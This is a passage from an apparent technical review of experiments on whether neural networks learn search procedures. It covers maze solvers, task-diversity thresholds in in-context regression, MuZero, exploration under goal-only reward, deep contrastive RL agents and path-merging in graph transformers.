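Training on mazes with p = 0.01 instead of no loops sharply raised average accuracy across all test mazes, especially for DT-Net. The researchers suggest that the network may have switched to a different kind of algorithm that can handle loops. But as p rose further, the networks became worse at solving mazes larger than those in training. Only the DT-Net trained without loops solved larger loop-free mazes perfectly. The networks trained with loops also produced less consistent outputs, which the researchers couldn't match to any known algorithm.

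This fits poorly with the idea that more varied problems push a network towards search. The loops removed the easy rule, in line with the 2019 argument, but what the networks learned instead generalised less well to larger mazes. This could be because dead-end filling needs only local information at each step, while finding the shortest path around a loop requires comparing the lengths of two routes, which is harder to learn from mazes of 25 cells. Changing the architecture made less difference than changing the mazes. DT-Net and a simpler implicit network generalised about equally well when they trained on the same mix of mazes.

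## How many different training tasks a network needs

Adding loops changed the mix of training mazes, but Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 conjecture is mainly about the number of different tasks. The cleanest experiments on that number test whether a network memorises its training tasks or learns a general procedure, which in these experiments is a statistical method rather than search. They are clean because researchers can write down exactly what a memorising network and a generalising network would each answer.

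### Two rival predictors

In-context learning means that a network picks up a task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied it with linear regression. Each task is a hidden list of D numbers, w. The transformer sees examples (x, y), where x is a random list of D numbers and

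y = w·x + noise,

and has to predict y for the next x. In the main experiments, D was 8, the noise had variance σ² = 0.25, and each sequence contained up to 16 examples.

The researchers drew M tasks from a normal distribution and trained the network only on those. Each training sequence had new values of x and new noise, so the network could memorise the M hidden lists but not whole sequences. The researchers then tested the network on the training tasks and on new tasks from the same distribution.

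The best predictor for someone who knows the M training tasks is an average of them, weighted by how well each fits the examples so far:

w_avg = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, where pᵢ is proportional to exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²).

Here wᵢ is the i-th training task, and the weights pᵢ add up to one. For new tasks, the best predictor is ridge regression:

w_ridge = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where X contains the x values seen so far, y contains their answers and I is the identity matrix. It finds the line that best fits the examples, with a pull towards zero that weakens as examples accumulate. The training tasks don't appear in the formula, so it suits any task.

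For an invented example in one dimension, let the two training tasks be w = 1 and w = −1, and the new task w = 2. Every example has x = 1, and the noise happens to be zero. After one example of the new task, y = 2, the first training task is off by 1 and the second by 3. Their weights are proportional to e⁻² and e⁻¹⁸, so the average is almost exactly 1. Ridge regression gives 2/(1 + 0.25) = 1.6. The predictions for the next y are:

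| Examples seen | Training task (y = 1), averaging | Training task (y = 1), ridge | New task (y = 2), averaging | New task (y = 2), ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.78 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.88 |

Averaging is better on the training task, but it can't predict more than 1, however many examples of the new task it gets. A network that answers 1.6 after one example behaves like ridge regression, and one that answers 1 behaves like averaging.

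Raventós and colleagues measured the mean squared difference between the network's predictions and those of each predictor. This is more informative than accuracy on new tasks, which would rise with M even in a network that only averaged, because a larger set of training tasks covers the possibilities more densely. Training error is computed only on the training tasks, so averaging always minimizes it. A network that ends up closer to ridge regression has therefore learned a procedure with slightly higher training error.

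### The threshold

With up to about 64 training tasks, an eight-layer transformer performed almost exactly like the averaging predictor and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks increased further, the transformer gradually approached ridge regression, though much faster than the averaging predictor did.

To find a threshold in this gradual change, the researchers trained on two and four times as many sequences without adding tasks. The extra training moved the network away from ridge regression when the number of tasks was below a threshold, and closer to it, even on the training tasks, when the number was above. The threshold was between 2¹⁴ (16,384) and 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks. Doubling the number of training steps instead gave the same threshold.

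To test whether the network had simply lacked time to memorise so many tasks, the researchers trained a four-layer transformer for two million steps instead of 500,000. Its threshold stayed between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. They also tested whether the network might only have a blurred memory of its tasks. They replaced each task in the averaging predictor with a cloud of similar tasks, of the best possible width, but the network still did better on new tasks than this predictor.

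The threshold depends on the network and the problem. Making the small transformer wider or deeper raised it, presumably because a larger network can memorise more tasks. A penalty on large weights lowered it but also made predictions worse. The threshold only doubled each time D doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with D.

These results support part of the 2019 conjecture. Training on more tasks favours the general procedure, and more training on too few tasks doesn't produce it. But the toy model behind the conjecture doesn't describe what a network does before it reaches its final solution.

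### When training stops

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, followed two-layer transformers through training on the same kind of problem. Each larger set of training tasks contained all the smaller ones, so the researchers could compare every network on a task that all of them had seen.

By the end of training, networks trained on up to 128 tasks behaved like the averaging predictor, and those trained on 362 or more behaved like ridge regression. Networks trained on 182 or 256 tasks were in between. This threshold is far lower than the one for the eight-layer transformer, but the networks and noise levels also differed, so the number of tasks needed doesn't carry over from one set-up to another.

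In networks trained on 16 to 128 tasks, error on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose again as the networks specialised in their training tasks. So 64 tasks would seem enough for a network to learn a general procedure if training stopped early, but not if it ran to the end. Raventós and colleagues had seen the same fall and rise in their small transformer. The step at which it came closest to ridge regression grew roughly as M^0.47, where M is the number of training tasks, so ten times as many tasks delayed that step about threefold.

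Carroll and colleagues explain the detour as a trade-off between error and complexity, using a result from Bayesian statistics. After n examples, a solution with average error ℓ and complexity λ has a cost of roughly

nℓ + λ log n,

and the solution with the lower cost is more probable. Suppose, as an invented example, that ridge regression has an error 0.01 higher than averaging but a complexity 20 lower. The complexity term favours ridge regression at first. Since n grows faster than log n, averaging wins after about 20,000 examples. With more tasks, the gap in error shrinks and averaging becomes more complex, which postpones the switch.

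The researchers estimated complexity by measuring how quickly error rises when the weights move slightly away from the trained solution. As expected, the complexity of the memorising networks rose with M and passed that of ridge regression at about the point where the detours began. But once M exceeded 32 tasks, it stopped rising, possibly because those networks only approximated the averaging predictor.

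The theory also implies that networks should always stop using ridge regression eventually, but those above the threshold never did. Carroll and colleagues leave open whether this is due to limited capacity, too little training or a difference between Bayesian statistics and gradient-based training. For sequences generated by Markov chains, in which the next symbol depends only on recent ones, *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) suggests a true limit, hypothesising that the network would never memorise the chains if there were more than roughly 7,000 different ones.

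The detour isn't specific to regression. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found it in two other tasks as well: classifying items and estimating the contents of an urn from the balls drawn so far. They place a network h between a generalising predictor G and a memorising predictor M with a single number,

½ + [d(h, G) − d(h, M)] / 2d(G, M),

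where d is the distance between two sets of predictions. The result is 0 for a network that matches G and 1 for one that matches M. Plotting it against both the number of tasks and the number of training steps shows where each kind of behaviour occurs, which a single test at the end of training can't do.

### Number of tasks and network size

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) varied the number of tasks and the size of the network together. They made each task by scrambling images of handwritten digits with a random linear transformation and shuffling the labels. The network saw a sequence of labelled images from one task and had to label the next one.

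A simple network that saw only one image at a time could fit more tasks as it got larger, roughly in proportion to its size, but it never generalised to new ones. Transformers that saw whole sequences did generalise, provided they were large enough and had at least 8,192 training tasks. The researchers distinguished three kinds of behaviour by checking whether accuracy improved from the first image in a sequence to the last:

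| Behaviour | Improves on training tasks | Improves on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Memorises the tasks | No, already accurate at the start | No |
| Identifies which training task it is in | Yes | No |
| Learns from the examples | Yes | Yes |

As the number of training tasks grew, the transformers moved down the table. A transformer trained only on digits could then learn to classify pictures of clothing with 62% accuracy from 99 labelled examples. A separate network trained by ordinary gradient descent on the same number of examples reached 51%.

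A larger network helped generalisation here but raised the threshold in Raventós and colleagues' regression experiments. These results can both hold because a network needs a minimum capacity to carry out the general procedure, and capacity beyond that lets it memorise more tasks. Kirsch and colleagues found that, across architectures, performance depended more on how much information a network could hold while processing a sequence than on its number of parameters.

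Two findings complicate the search for a threshold. At around 6,000 tasks, networks whose training differed only in the random seed either memorised or generalised, with almost nothing in between, so an average over seeds would hide the split. The second finding is that networks often trained for thousands of steps with almost no improvement before they began to generalise, and this delay grew with the number of tasks. With a limit of 50,000 steps, too many tasks could therefore leave a network with no useful procedure. Using the same labelling for part of each training batch removed the delay, much as a curriculum might, because the network could memorise something easy first.

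### An agent that already searches

Sokoban agents also did better on new levels when they had trained on more levels, but it was unclear whether this came from better search. A study of MuZero shows that the same pattern can appear in an agent whose search procedure never changes. MuZero learns to predict the consequences of its actions and uses Monte Carlo tree search over these predictions to choose its moves. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, trained it on different numbers of levels in Procgen, a set of 16 video games with automatically generated levels. The scores are averages over the games, scaled so that 1 is the maximum in the benchmark's normalisation:

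| Training levels per game | Score on training levels | Score on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Unlimited | 0.71 | 0.68 |

The results for 10 and 100 levels come from a single run each, but the trend is large. MuZero used the same search procedure throughout, yet it failed almost completely on new levels when trained on only ten. How well search works depends on the predictions it uses, which also have to generalise. So a network that does poorly on new levels may still be searching, and improvement with more training levels doesn't show that it has started to search.

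Anand and colleagues also compared MuZero with a similar agent that didn't search. After training on 500 levels, the agent without search scored 0.36 on new levels. Training it to predict several steps ahead raised this to 0.45, and the full MuZero reached 0.50. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning to predict, without using the predictions to plan. The researchers add that very shallow planning, perhaps a single step, may be enough in these games.

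### What a search experiment would have to copy

Like the regression studies, an experiment on search could use many finely spaced settings of one training condition and compare the networks with at least two predictors that give different answers. For example, researchers could train networks on 10, 100, 1,000 or more fixed graphs, with different start and goal nodes. A memorising predictor would find the training graph most similar to the test graph and return its stored answer. A search predictor would run breadth-first search on the test graph itself. The researchers could create test graphs on which the two predictors give different answers by moving one distant edge in a training graph so that the right first step changes. They would then count how often each network matched each predictor, at several points in training and with many seeds.

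The main difficulty is that puzzles allow more than two kinds of solution. In regression, the two candidates are the best possible predictor for the training tasks and the best possible predictor for all tasks. A maze network can memorise, search, or use a third method, filling in dead ends. The experiment would therefore need a predictor for each plausible rule, and test problems on which the rules and search give different answers.

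An experiment on the number of tasks also has to separate that number from the amount of practice on each task. If the total amount of training stays fixed, doubling the number of tasks halves the examples of each. *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) therefore trains a network on 16 tasks for twice as long as a network on eight, so that both get the same practice per task. Other control networks train without the tasks most closely related to the test task, because a larger set is more likely to contain a near-copy of it.

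No one seems to have run the full experiment for search, but several studies contain parts of it. *Planning with Transformers* (2026) reduces the training set from 500 examples per problem size to 5. In BlocksWorld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, failures first appear at around 100 examples or fewer, and with 5 the network solves only a few of the larger problems. These success rates show how much data the network needs, but not what it learned. Guez and colleagues compared only three numbers of Sokoban levels, and Saparov and colleagues varied the mix of graph problems. Knutson and colleagues came close to the full experiment by comparing their maze networks with dead-end filling, but they varied the mix of mazes instead of the number.

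Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Context and Diversity Matter*, applied the idea of two rival procedures to networks that predict what an agent will observe next in mazes and in a pole-balancing task. A network can either recognise which training environment it is in or learn a new environment from its observations. Their theory predicts that learning is more likely when there are many training environments and each is fairly simple, and they report experiments consistent with it. The experiments test whether a network can form a model of an unfamiliar maze, which a search would need, but not whether it uses the model to compare routes.

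## Learning from reward given only at the goal

More training levels help an agent only if it sometimes succeeds on them. The Sokoban agents earned a point for each box they placed, but in other tasks the agent earns nothing until it reaches the goal. Lengthening such a task makes both the solution harder to work out and the first reward harder to find. A network may then fail before it has had a chance to learn to search.

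### How a longer task hides the reward

Suppose a puzzle offers b moves at every step and only one sequence of D moves solves it. An untrained agent that moves at random finds that sequence with probability p = 1/bᴰ, and its chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With three moves per step and 1,024 attempts, this gives:

| Moves needed | Chance per attempt | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
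|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 81 | 12.6 | over 99.9% |
| 6 | 1 in 729 | 1.4 | 75% |
| 8 | 1 in 6,561 | 0.16 | 14% |
| 12 | 1 in 531,441 | 0.002 | 0.2% |

Doubling the length from 6 to 12 moves makes success 729 times rarer. Many training methods stop working without any successes. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the agent attempts the same problem several times, and training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Training then makes the moves in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. If every attempt earns 0, they are all average and the weights don't change, whether or not the network has enough layers to search. A network that learns from labelled answers avoids this because it gets a correction on every problem.

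Many real tasks are easier than this calculation suggests, since they have several solutions or allow detours. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) measures a task's difficulty by roughly how many moves ahead an algorithm must search exhaustively before random play from that point shows which moves are good. Bounds based on this measure correlated closely with the results of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, across 155 environments. A long task can therefore be easy to learn if good early moves noticeably raise the chance of success under random play. *The configurable tree graph (CT-graph)* (2023) describes a much harder benchmark, a branching tree that gives a reward of 1 at a single end point and 0 everywhere else.

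### When easier problems supply the first success

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, show that a model can fail to learn because it never gets a first success. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on star graphs, in which several branches lead out from a central start node and only one ends at the goal. The model could write out its reasoning, so it could search in text rather than in a single forward pass. It earned a reward only if its whole path was right.

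On graphs with ten branches of ten nodes each, the model never succeeded. Standard reinforcement learning didn't help, and neither did three methods meant to give a more informative signal or encourage more varied attempts. One of these methods scores each reasoning step by how much it raises the chance of success. It estimates that chance before and after the step by completing the attempt several times from each point. If every completion fails, both estimates are zero and the step gets no credit.

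The researchers then kept the training algorithm but changed the training problems, mixing easier graphs in equal proportions with the hard ones:

| Easier graphs in the mix | Ten-branch task | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| 5 branches of 5 nodes | Learned | Solved both kinds |
| 2 branches of 5 nodes | Not learned | Often explored only two branches |
| 5 branches of 2 nodes | Not learned | Looked up the answer in the edge list, without backtracking |
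| All three | Learned | Solved all four kinds |

A model trained only on the five-by-five graphs solved about 65% of the ten-by-ten ones. The original failure was therefore one of exploration, since the same model could carry out the necessary procedure after learning it on easier graphs. But training on easier graphs worked only if they required that procedure. A shortcut could half solve the two unsuccessful mixtures, and the model learned that instead.

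A denser signal didn't guarantee success either. The researchers scored the steps using models that could already solve many of the hard graphs, which produced a usable signal for 50–60% of steps. The model being trained still failed, and its answers often turned into repeated characters or words.

The length of the path doesn't fully explain the initial failure, since a model that picked a branch at random and followed it without mistakes would succeed 10% of the time. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) describes a similar case with 25 branches, where a random first step is right 4% of the time. With 16 attempts per problem, a model that chose at random and then followed the path accurately would solve about half the problems. The pretrained model solved none of 50 because what it had learned about path-finding biased it towards a wrong branch, so pretraining can make exploration worse than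 choosing a branch at random.

### A sliding puzzle with 120 positions

In *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing*, Hu, Cai and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) trained a transformer on a sliding puzzle small enough to list every position. The board has two rows and three columns, with five numbered tiles and a blank. The researchers combined single slides into moves that always leave the blank in the middle column. The agent can swap the blank with the tile above or below it, or rotate the three tiles in the left or right half. The puzzle then has 120 reachable positions, with three moves from each.

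The transformer has one layer and about 14,000 parameters. It receives the start and target positions, then outputs moves one at a time without seeing the boards in between. It earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the target within 12 moves and 0 otherwise. The researchers started from random weights and trained it with GRPO on 500 pairs of positions, making 1,024 attempts at each pair in each of 1,000 rounds. They ran one experiment with targets 4 moves away and another with targets 6 moves away, using a single seed. The first reward is easy to find at these distances, since the calculation above gives about 12 successes per four-move pair in the first round and one or two per six-move pair, not counting successes that take a detour.

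Hu and colleagues then measured how far the network's behaviour on different problems had converged. A decision point is a problem together with the moves made so far. Two decision points belong to the same group if the network's rounded move probabilities match there and at every later choice. The compression ratio is

R = 1 − (number of groups) / (number of decision points),

counting only decision points that the network is reasonably likely to reach. If 1,000 decision points fall into 75 groups, R is 0.925.

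The ratio started near 1 because the untrained network behaved almost identically everywhere. It fell as the network began to treat problems differently, then rose as different problems came to share their remaining moves. With probabilities rounded to four decimal places, it ended at about 0.93 for distance 4 and 0.84 for distance 6. Hu and colleagues see this as support for their theory that reinforcement learning merges the routes for many problems into a tree with many entrances and one exit.

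The result bears on that theory but gives little evidence about search. A network that had memorised the right moves would also show compression, since different problems often end with the same few moves. The puzzle also requires little search. Making the same move twice undoes it, so there are at most 3 × 2³ = 24 possible shortest solutions with four moves and 96 with six. The network could learn to recognise which of these fits by comparing the start and target. Although the 200 test pairs were new, their solutions come from the same short list.

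### Learning from goals reached by accident

Contrastive reinforcement learning gets around the missing first reward by learning from whatever the agent happens to reach. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, applied it to ten simulated tasks involving a robot arm, a four-legged "Ant" and a humanoid. Several of the tasks take place in mazes. The method works as follows:

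1. The agent receives a goal and acts for up to 1,000 steps, and the program stores what happened.
2. Training picks a state s and action a from a stored run, and a later state g from the same run. It treats g as the goal, even if the agent was trying to go elsewhere. States from other runs serve as wrong answers.
3. One network turns s and a into a list of numbers, φ(s, a), and another turns g into a list ψ(g). Together they form the critic, which scores the match by closeness: f(s, a, g) = −‖φ(s, a) − ψ(g)‖.
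4. Training adjusts the critic to minimise −log[exp f(s, a, g) / Σⱼ exp f(s, a, gⱼ)], where the sum covers the true later state and the wrong answers. This moves φ(s, a) closer to what actually followed and away from the rest.
5. A third network, the actor, learns to choose actions that the critic scores highly for the goal the agent has received.

The paper prints the score without the minus sign, which would reverse its meaning.

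An agent that tries to reach the far end of a maze but falls over after two steps still learns which actions lead two steps forward. The researchers used the reward for being near the goal only to measure performance, so their study shows what an agent can learn from its failures but does not compare sparse reward with dense reward.

### Deeper networks and sudden jumps

Earlier networks for these tasks typically had about four layers. Wang and colleagues tried 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, deepening the actor and critic together. They used residual networks, which are easier to train at great depth. The table gives the average number of steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spent near the goal in some of the tasks:

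| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Arm Push Easy | 308 | 762 |
| Ant Hardest Maze | 215 | 387 |
| Ant Big Maze | 61 | 441 |
| Ant U5-Maze | 1.0 | 61 |
| Humanoid, no maze | 12.6 | 649 |
| Humanoid U-Maze | 3.2 | 159 |
| Humanoid Big Maze | 0.06 | 59 |

The paper lists a 1,051-fold improvement for the last task, but the deep network was near the goal only 6% of the time, and the shallow one almost never was.

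Performance often jumped at a particular depth, such as 8 layers in Ant Big Maze and 64 in Humanoid U-Maze. In the humanoid task without a maze, the 4-layer agent collapsed or threw itself towards the goal, while the 16-layer agent walked upright. In the U-Maze, the 64-layer agent struggled and fell, but a 256-layer agent vaulted over the wall. Performance there kept improving up to 1,024 layers, although at that depth the researchers had to limit the actor to 512 layers because its training became unstable.

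These are jumps in physical skill, and it's unclear whether they involve looking further ahead. An agent that vaults the wall no longer has to plan a way around it. The performance measure also combines reaching the goal with staying there, and *Arrive and Survive* (2026) reports that agents trained by this method often reach the goal but fail to stay there safely. On every task in that paper's depth comparison, its modified method did at least as well with 8 layers as the original did with 64. In *Three Steps at a Time* (2026), a 2-layer network that learned from sequences of three actions performed about as well in Ant Hardest Maze as a 16-layer network trained the usual way. The depth a task needs depends on the training method, so it doesn't measure how many steps of planning the task requires.

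### Depth, width and exploration

Wang and colleagues also made the networks wider, but they did not compare depth and width at matched size. In three tasks, a network with 8 layers of width 256 outperformed 4-layer networks with widths up to 2,048. A stack of d layers of width w has roughly dw² weights, so the widest network had about 32 times as many as the 8-layer one. The advantage of depth therefore can't be explained by a larger number of weights. A matched comparison would take little compute, since a 4-layer network of width about 362 would be the same size as the 8-layer one.

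A deeper network could help an agent learn more from its experience or gather better experience. To separate these effects, the researchers trained three networks at once. One acted in the environment, and the other two, one deep and one shallow, learned only from the experience it stored. When the acting network was deep, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one in all three tasks tested. When the acting network was shallow, both learners did poorly. So even a network with enough capacity can fail because of poor exploration, and a deep network's results reflect both its capacity and its experience.

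The advantage of depth also depended on the algorithm. Three common methods that use reward gained nothing from more than four layers. When contrastive learning used a fixed set of recorded data, performance fell sharply with depth in two of three tasks.

### Goals farther away than in training

Wang and colleagues trained the Ant in a U-shaped maze on starts and goals at most 3 units apart, then tested it on goals up to 6 units away. The 4-layer network reached only the nearest test goal, 4 units away. The 16-layer network had moderate success, and the 64-layer network sometimes reached the farthest goal. The researchers call this partial stitching, in which the agent combines short trips into a longer one.

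An agent could do this by planning a sequence of waypoints, but it could also use a good estimate of distance. If the critic gives higher scores to nearby positions that have a shorter path through the maze to the goal, the agent only has to keep moving to higher-scoring positions. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, connect success on distant goals to a property they call planning invariance, which means that the agent chooses the same action for a distant goal as for a waypoint on the way there. They prove that, under some assumptions, a policy with this property that can reach nearby goals should also reach arbitrarily distant ones. An agent can have the property without generating or comparing waypoints when it acts.

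The 3-unit limit also applied only to the goals the agent received. Contrastive training uses every place the agent visits, so an agent that overshot its goal could have provided examples of longer trips.

Wang and colleagues looked inside the networks only by visualising their outputs and representations. In a maze where the Ant first has to move away from the goal, the 4-layer critic gave high scores to positions close to the goal in a straight line, even those behind a wall. The 64-layer critic's scores followed the route through the maze. The deep network's representations of different states near the goal were also more spread out. This is evidence that the deep critic had learned the shape of the maze. But each task uses a fixed maze, so training could store distances along the route in the weights. The researchers used no probes for future steps and no causal interventions, so their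 results don't establish that any of the networks plan.

### Few controlled tests of reward sparsity

A follow-up, *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025), used a grid with no walls, where the agent can pick up boxes instead of pushing them, so it can never get a box permanently stuck. Some of the algorithms it compared used a reward of 1 for having every box in place, while others, including contrastive learning, used no reward.

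In one experiment, one of three boxes was already on its target during training, so the agent had to move only two. In the test, it had to move all three. Most methods did nearly as well in the test as in training, and larger critics narrowed the gap. The larger critics were both deeper and wider, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of depth from that of width. One reward-based method performed poorly, and the researchers think this was probably because it explored poorly.

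Another experiment trained agents to move boxes between neighbouring quarters of the board, then tested them on moves to the diagonally opposite quarter. DQN, a standard method that updates its estimate of future reward using its own estimate for the next state, was almost perfect with one box but solved none of the four-box tests. Agents sometimes moved a box diagonally too early and reached arrangements they had never seen in training. Bortkiewicz and colleagues measured success rates and did not look for plans inside the networks.

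Few experiments have tested how reward sparsity affects learned search. *Sliding Puzzles Gym* (2024) rewards agents according to how far each tile is from its place, but it is meant to test how well they learn from images. *PACE* (2026) uses a 3×3 sliding puzzle alongside Sokoban to study when an agent should make decisions. Neither study compares dense and goal-only rewards on the same task and then tests whether the networks search.

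The 3×3 puzzle would suit such a comparison. It has 181,440 reachable positions, and every move is reversible, so an early mistake can't make the puzzle unsolvable. Researchers could vary the distance to the goal under both kinds of reward, then train the same network on solved examples. If it learned from the examples but not from its own play, poor exploration would be the likely cause of the failure. Researchers would still need to test whether the successful networks search.

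## Path-finding in graphs, with the training examples and model size varied

An agent that learns only from reward may fail because it never reaches the goal. Saparov and colleagues avoided this problem by training small transformers on graphs labelled with the right answer. They varied the kind of graph, its size and the size of the network.

### The task as a small proof

The network receives the edges of a graph without cycles, in random order. As in the example with nodes A to H, it has a single forward pass to output the next node on a path from the start to the goal.

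Finding a path in a graph is equivalent to finding a proof from simple if-then rules. In an example from the paper, Alice is a mammal. If she is a mammal, she is warm-blooded and has fur. If she is warm-blooded, she can shiver, and if she has fur, she sheds. To prove that Alice can shiver, the right first step is "Alice is warm-blooded". The route to the goal and the wrong branch are each two steps long, so the lookahead is 2.

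The researchers also trained networks on sentences of this kind, with invented words in place of the nodes. Training went much as it did with plain graphs.

### Three sets of training graphs

The main experiment used a transformer with six layers, one attention head per layer and a hidden size of 16. The researchers trained one such network on each of several sets of graphs, with up to 41 nodes per graph and 883 million examples per network.

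The "naive" generator puts the nodes in order and gives each new node one to four parents, picked at random from the earlier nodes. These graphs rarely need more than one or two steps of lookahead, partly because their paths are short. A random parent is on average about halfway back to the first node, so walking back from the 41st node to the first takes only about four steps. A large lookahead also requires both a distant goal and a wrong branch about as long as the path to it. Such graphs become exponentially rarer as the lookahead increases, and lookaheads above six almost never occur.

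In the "star" graphs, several chains of equal length lead out from the start, and the goal is at the end of one of them. The "balanced" generator first builds a chain of exactly L edges from start to goal, then adds wrong branches of L or L + 1 edges. It also adds a chain that leads into the start, and extra nodes that disguise the pattern. The results on new graphs were:

| Training graphs | Accuracy on new graphs |
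|---|---|
| Naive | Low at larger lookaheads, even at 5, which did occur in training |
| Star | Reasonable on balanced graphs, worse on naive ones |
| Balanced, lookahead up to 20 | Nearly perfect on all three kinds |
| Balanced, lookahead up to 12 | Generalised to lookaheads of 13 and 14, but no further |

The networks had the same design and number of training examples, so the results are good evidence that the mix of problems matters. They don't show which feature of the mix matters most, because the balanced graphs both make long lookaheads common and remove surface cues. Long lookaheads alone don't seem to be enough, since the star graphs had them too. With only one network per training set, the random seed could also explain some of the differences.

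The result for lookaheads of 13 and 14 is harder to interpret. A network that had only memorised patterns up to length 12 would probably fail at 13, but a general search procedure should not stop at 14 unless the network has too few layers to continue. The researchers therefore examined the procedure the network had learned.

### Path-merging on a chain of nine nodes

Saparov and colleagues found that their networks search from every node at once. They call the procedure path-merging. The activations for each node hold a set of nodes that can be reached from it. In each layer, attention copies the set of a node at the edge of this range and merges the two sets. On a chain that runs from node 1 to node 9, node 1's set can grow like this:

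| After layer | Nodes known to be reachable from node 1 | Where the new information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | The edge from 1 to 2 |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | Node 2, whose set contains 3 |
| 3 | 2 to 5 | Node 3, whose set contains 4 and 5 |
| 4 | 2 to 9 | Node 5, whose set contains 6 to 9 |

The range can double in each layer because every other node's set also grows. After ℓ layers, the range is at most 2^(ℓ−1) steps, or 8 for four layers and 32 for six. A procedure that advanced one step per layer would need eight layers to connect node 1 to node 9.

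In a branching graph, the sets cover all the branches at once, and the right answer is a neighbour of the start from which the goal can be reached. This counts as search under the definition used here because the network works out which nodes lie ahead, checks for the goal and chooses accordingly. Unlike depth-first search, it never follows one branch and then backtracks.

### Recovering the procedure from the network

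The researchers did not assume path-merging when they reconstructed the computation. They set each attention weight to zero and, separately, raised it to the largest value in its row. They needed the second change because some attention heads attend to every token except the one whose information they pass on. To see which parts of the input an operation depended on, they replaced a node's number with one that wasn't in the graph, or erased information about a token's position.

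They applied this analysis to 2,000 new graphs, 100 for each lookahead. They counted a graph as explained by path-merging only if an unbroken series of merges carried information about every node on the correct path into the final answer. Path-merging explained almost all the graphs for the trained networks, but the analysis did not find it in an untrained network, so the method doesn't detect path-merging in every network. However, the analysis discards operations that don't fit the hypothesis, and the researchers acknowledge that the network may also use other algorithms or heuristics on some graphs.

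In the network trained on lookaheads up to 20, nodes on the correct path mostly copied information from one step away in layers 1 and 2, two steps away in layer 3 and four steps away in layer 4. These distances match the table, except that each node copied from earlier nodes, so the search ran backwards from the goal. The network trained on lookaheads up to 12 seemed to search backwards in some layers and forwards in others. The researchers suspect that the direction depends on the random seed.

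The analysis also suggests why the network failed beyond a lookahead of 14. Many merges did not use the largest sets available, so the range grew more slowly than it could have. Training did not correct this, because six layers are more than the network needs for the lookaheads in the training examples. The network had learned a real search procedure, but its range was only about what training required. The Sokoban agent's planned routes faded on large boards for a similar reason.

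### Larger graphs and larger networks

The researchers then tested whether the ability to learn search scales:

| Task | Held fixed | Varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the next node directly | 8 layers, hidden size 16 | Maximum graph size, 14 seeds each | The share of seeds that learned the task fell almost to zero |
| Name the next node directly | Up to 31 nodes | Network size, 4 seeds each | No clear link between size and the training needed |
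| Depth-first search with written steps | 3 layers | Maximum graph size | Learned at every size tested, but with increasing difficulty |
| Depth-first search with written steps | Up to 35 nodes | Network size | Larger networks needed fewer examples but more computation |
| Selection-inference with written steps | 4 layers | Maximum graph size | Increasing difficulty |
| Selection-inference with written steps | Up to 45 nodes | Network size | No benefit from larger networks |

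In the first experiment, a seed counted as successful if its network reached 99.5% accuracy in training within 236 million examples. Even among the successful networks, the lowest error on new graphs rose faster and faster as the graphs grew. Larger graphs have longer edge lists and allow longer lookaheads, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two causes the difficulty.

The researchers varied the network's size by increasing its hidden dimension. Larger networks reached a plateau in their error sooner, but they didn't leave it sooner. Switching to a position encoding common in current language models made no difference.

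In the last four experiments, the network writes out its search in steps. For depth-first search, it receives the graph and a list of the nodes visited so far, and names the next node to visit. The list serves as its memory, so a fixed number of layers is enough. Selection-inference splits each step in two: the network first selects a visited node that still has an unvisited neighbour, then names one of that node's unvisited neighbours.

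On large graphs, networks were good at selecting a node but poor at naming its neighbour, even though naming a neighbour only requires finding an edge and checking it against the list. So at least part of the difficulty with large graphs seems to come from looking things up in a long input rather than from looking far ahead.

Saparov and colleagues suggest from these results that larger transformers will not learn to search robustly with standard training. This is a large extrapolation from the tiny networks they tested, and they acknowledge that much larger ones might learn to search. They also suggest trying a curriculum or a transformer that applies its layers repeatedly. Extra width did not make the direct task easier to learn within the range they tested, but they did not run a matching experiment on depth, which path-merging depends on much more directly.

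Whether model size helps also depends on the type of graph. Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, trained each four-layer transformer on a single fixed graph. The network received only two nodes and had to predict whether a path led from one to the other, so it had to store what it learned about the graph in its weights. With 100 nodes and ten seeds per setting, larger networks generalised better when the graph was a two-dimensional grid, but showed no comparable gain when it consisted of ten separate chains.

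The grid's edges run in only one direction along each dimension, so node B can be reached from node A exactly when none of B's coordinates is smaller than A's. A network that has learned the coordinates can answer by comparing them, without following any edges. A larger network may therefore perform better because it represents a familiar graph more accurately, rather than because it searches.

### Starting with easier graphs

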